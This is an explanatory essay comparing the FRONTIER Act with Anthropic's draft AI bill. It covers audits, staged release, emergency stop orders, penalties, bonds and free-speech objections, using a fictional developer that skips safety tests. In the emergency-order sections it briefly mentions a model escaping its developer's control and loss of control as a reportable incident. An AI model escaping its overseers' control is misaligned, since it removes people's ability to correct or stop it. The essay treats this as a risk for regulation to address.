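Audits move much of the checking to people outside the government. According to Policy Gradients, the FRONTIER Act has two levels of audit. Large developers would need a third party to confirm that they follow their own safety framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

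The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes this as ongoing assessment, with access to records at any time, rather than a verdict before each release. Dunnock could therefore launch its untested model and hope the verifier missed the gap. If the audit raised the chance of a finding from 50% to 90%, the break-even fine would fall from $1.47 billion to about $814 million.

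The developer would choose and pay the verifier, as the breast implant maker PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it passed turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

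Anthropic's draft bill requires evaluators to register but not to hold a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic later said it wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

### Staged release

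Under a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. If Dunnock could sell to only 5% of its customers in the first month, it would gain about $5 million from the breach that month instead of $100 million. A regulator that caught the breach within the month would need a fine of only about $12 million to cancel the gain. Limiting a release by mistake would also do less harm than banning it by mistake, since some customers would already have the model.

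Early use tends to reveal common problems but miss rare ones. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a trial of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it.

### What the government could do in the first days

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set similar thresholds for stopping a model and differ mainly in who decides. Both require an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

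Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, without going to court. The Secretary must normally let the developer respond and fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department is the only agency that could suspend a model, and it must petition a federal court to do so. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and must consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk justifying the order must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a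 model escaping its developer's control.

Suppose Dunnock's model goes on sale, and on day 4 an outside evaluator finds that it gives expert help with making a pathogen:

| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Deadline for the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department | Deadline for the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department |
| 8 | The Secretary orders Dunnock to stop, and sales end | The department asks a court for an order, and sales continue |
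| 10 | Dunnock asks for a hearing | The judge may have ruled, or may still be weighing the evidence |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing | Depends on the court |
| 47 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final | Depends on the court |

A judge can act quickly. In the surgical stapler case, the distributor got a temporary order in one day and a preliminary injunction in 20 days. But the department would need its evidence ready, and the evaluator's conclusion would not be enough by itself.

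Critics objected mainly to this part of the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Calvin also thought it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is under existing law, partly because it would prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Cimino also accepted that the bar for using this power can't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in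 court afterwards, because some AI mistakes cannot be undone. Mowshowitz noted that US workplace law already allows a judge to issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no judge can review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary makes it final. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, but can choose the officer who runs it. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in court, where the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Congress could require a judge to confirm each provisional order within, say, five days. The FAA's emergency orders against certificate holders already get an outside review that fast.

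Neither US proposal would stop Dunnock for skipping its tests. A missing test is a breach, but it doesn't show an imminent catastrophe. The Commission's interim power in the EU suits this case better because it requires only a breach and a risk of serious damage. Under either US proposal, a developer that does less testing also gives the government less evidence for an emergency order.

### Penalties that grow, and money paid in advance

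For breaches that are not emergencies, the FRONTIER Act relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The total Dunnock could owe depends on when a violation ends. If a missing risk assessment counts as a violation until Dunnock supplies it, the maximum fine over a 24-month case is $730 million for one violation and $1.46 billion for two, which is almost exactly Dunnock's break-even fine. If the violation ends when Dunnock retires the model after six months, it would take about eight violations to reach the break-even fine.

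A penalty that keeps growing reverses the usual effect of delay, because a longer case costs the developer more. But a regulator can increase the fine by working slowly, and a company like Siskin, the fictional maker of hiring software, could run up a large fine while it honestly disputes what a rule means. A law could stop the fine from growing while a court considers a serious challenge.

Disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. Dunnock gains about $3.3 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be enough to make it obey even if it had only a 50% chance of having to pay, two years later.

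Requiring a company to repay its profits ties the penalty to the size of its gain, but Dunnock would have to repay about 2.4 times its profit to offset the delay and its 50% chance of escaping a penalty. US insider trading law already allows penalties of up to three times the profit. For AI, the difficulty is measuring how much of a model's revenue came from the breach.

Under a bond, the developer would deposit money before release and lose it if there is a finding against it. If Dunnock gets its deposit back with interest when the case ends in its favour, delay no longer makes the penalty cheaper. The necessary amount falls from $1.47 billion to $1.2 billion. A start-up could not raise that much, so a flat bond would favour the largest companies.

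Insurance spreads the cost of an accident and gives the insurer a reason to inspect what it covers. Each US nuclear plant has to carry about $500 million of private insurance, and the industry shares the cost of a larger accident up to roughly $16 billion. But insurance normally excludes deliberate breaches, so it would help Dunnock's victims more than it would deter violations. Insurers would also have to price disasters that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with hurricanes, for which an industry models the losses.

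### Would a licence restrict free speech?

Some US opponents of licensing call it a *prior restraint*, an official ban on speech before it takes place. US courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech, or that publishing its code and weights is speech.

A case about encryption gives this argument some support. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but US export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

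The usual answer is that a law can regulate what software does without regulating what it expresses. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that code is speech, but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law was aimed at the unlocking. A rule about whether a model can help build a weapon could be defended in the same way, but a rule about which opinions it gives would be much harder to defend. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to accept that they did at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI.

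In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was not protected speech. Anthropic's draft fits this procedure because a judge decides before anything stops. The FRONTIER Act delays ordinary court review for up to 45 days, so it would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if courts treated releasing a model as speech.

Even then, extreme danger might justify an order. In March 1979 a federal judge barred The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information.

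### Internal use and published weights

A stop order can't recall model weights once they are published. Approval, a waiting period or an audit can work if it comes before publication. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as a change that could count as a substantial modification. If it did count, a developer that first sold access to a model and later published its weights would need a new report on the model's risks.

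The bill's emergency orders would cover Dunnock's modified versions of the banned model, and later models that it trains largely on the banned model's outputs, so Dunnock could not avoid an order by releasing a slightly changed model. The orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them. They would not bind an unconnected person who had downloaded the weights the week before the order.

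Checks tied to a release don't cover models that developers use only internally. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could restrict internal use and even development, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The bill counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, whereas California's SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would therefore have heard about the Hugging Face attack, though it might have struggled to show an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

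A fine or a bond can still apply after a developer has published a model's weights or retired the model. It can also cover internal use if the law regulates that use, but victims may find it hard to trace harm to a particular copy of the model.

### The case against new powers

The US government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives critics of new powers a good example. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), and Anthropic called it disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Access was back by 1 July, but the Commerce Department had still not explained the order (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*), so nobody outside the government can judge whether it prevented anything.

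A Secretary could use the FRONTIER Act's powers to punish or threaten a company. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. Hashim criticized Anthropic's draft but thought the company had written it to protect itself from a capricious government.

The June order shows that the government can already stop a model without a new law. Mowshowitz thinks a formal procedure would be better than the improvised one, which he blames for lasting damage to relations with allies and to trust in American technology. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give reasons, and a provisional order could last no more than 45 days. An official who relied on a different national security reason might still avoid those limits. Anthropic's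 draft would not prevent a repeat of the June order either, because, according to Cimino, it would leave export controls in place.

A mistaken stop does more harm when products are short-lived. If a model's use halves every six weeks, as it did at Vercel, a 45-day stop starting at launch would eliminate about half of the model's lifetime revenue. Users would also lose whatever the model did better than the alternatives, which could include finding security flaws before attackers do.

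Some of those users would move to foreign developers, which may face no similar order. This is a strong objection to a long review of every release, but a weaker one to an emergency power, which should affect few models. The Secretary of Health appears to have used the comparable power over drugs no more than once since 1962.

Staffing may be the most practical objection. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and modifications. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, sums up the concern. Licensed verifiers would do much of the daily work, but if officials could not check a verifier's conclusions, they would have to either trust a company that the developer pays or stop a model on evidence they do not understand.
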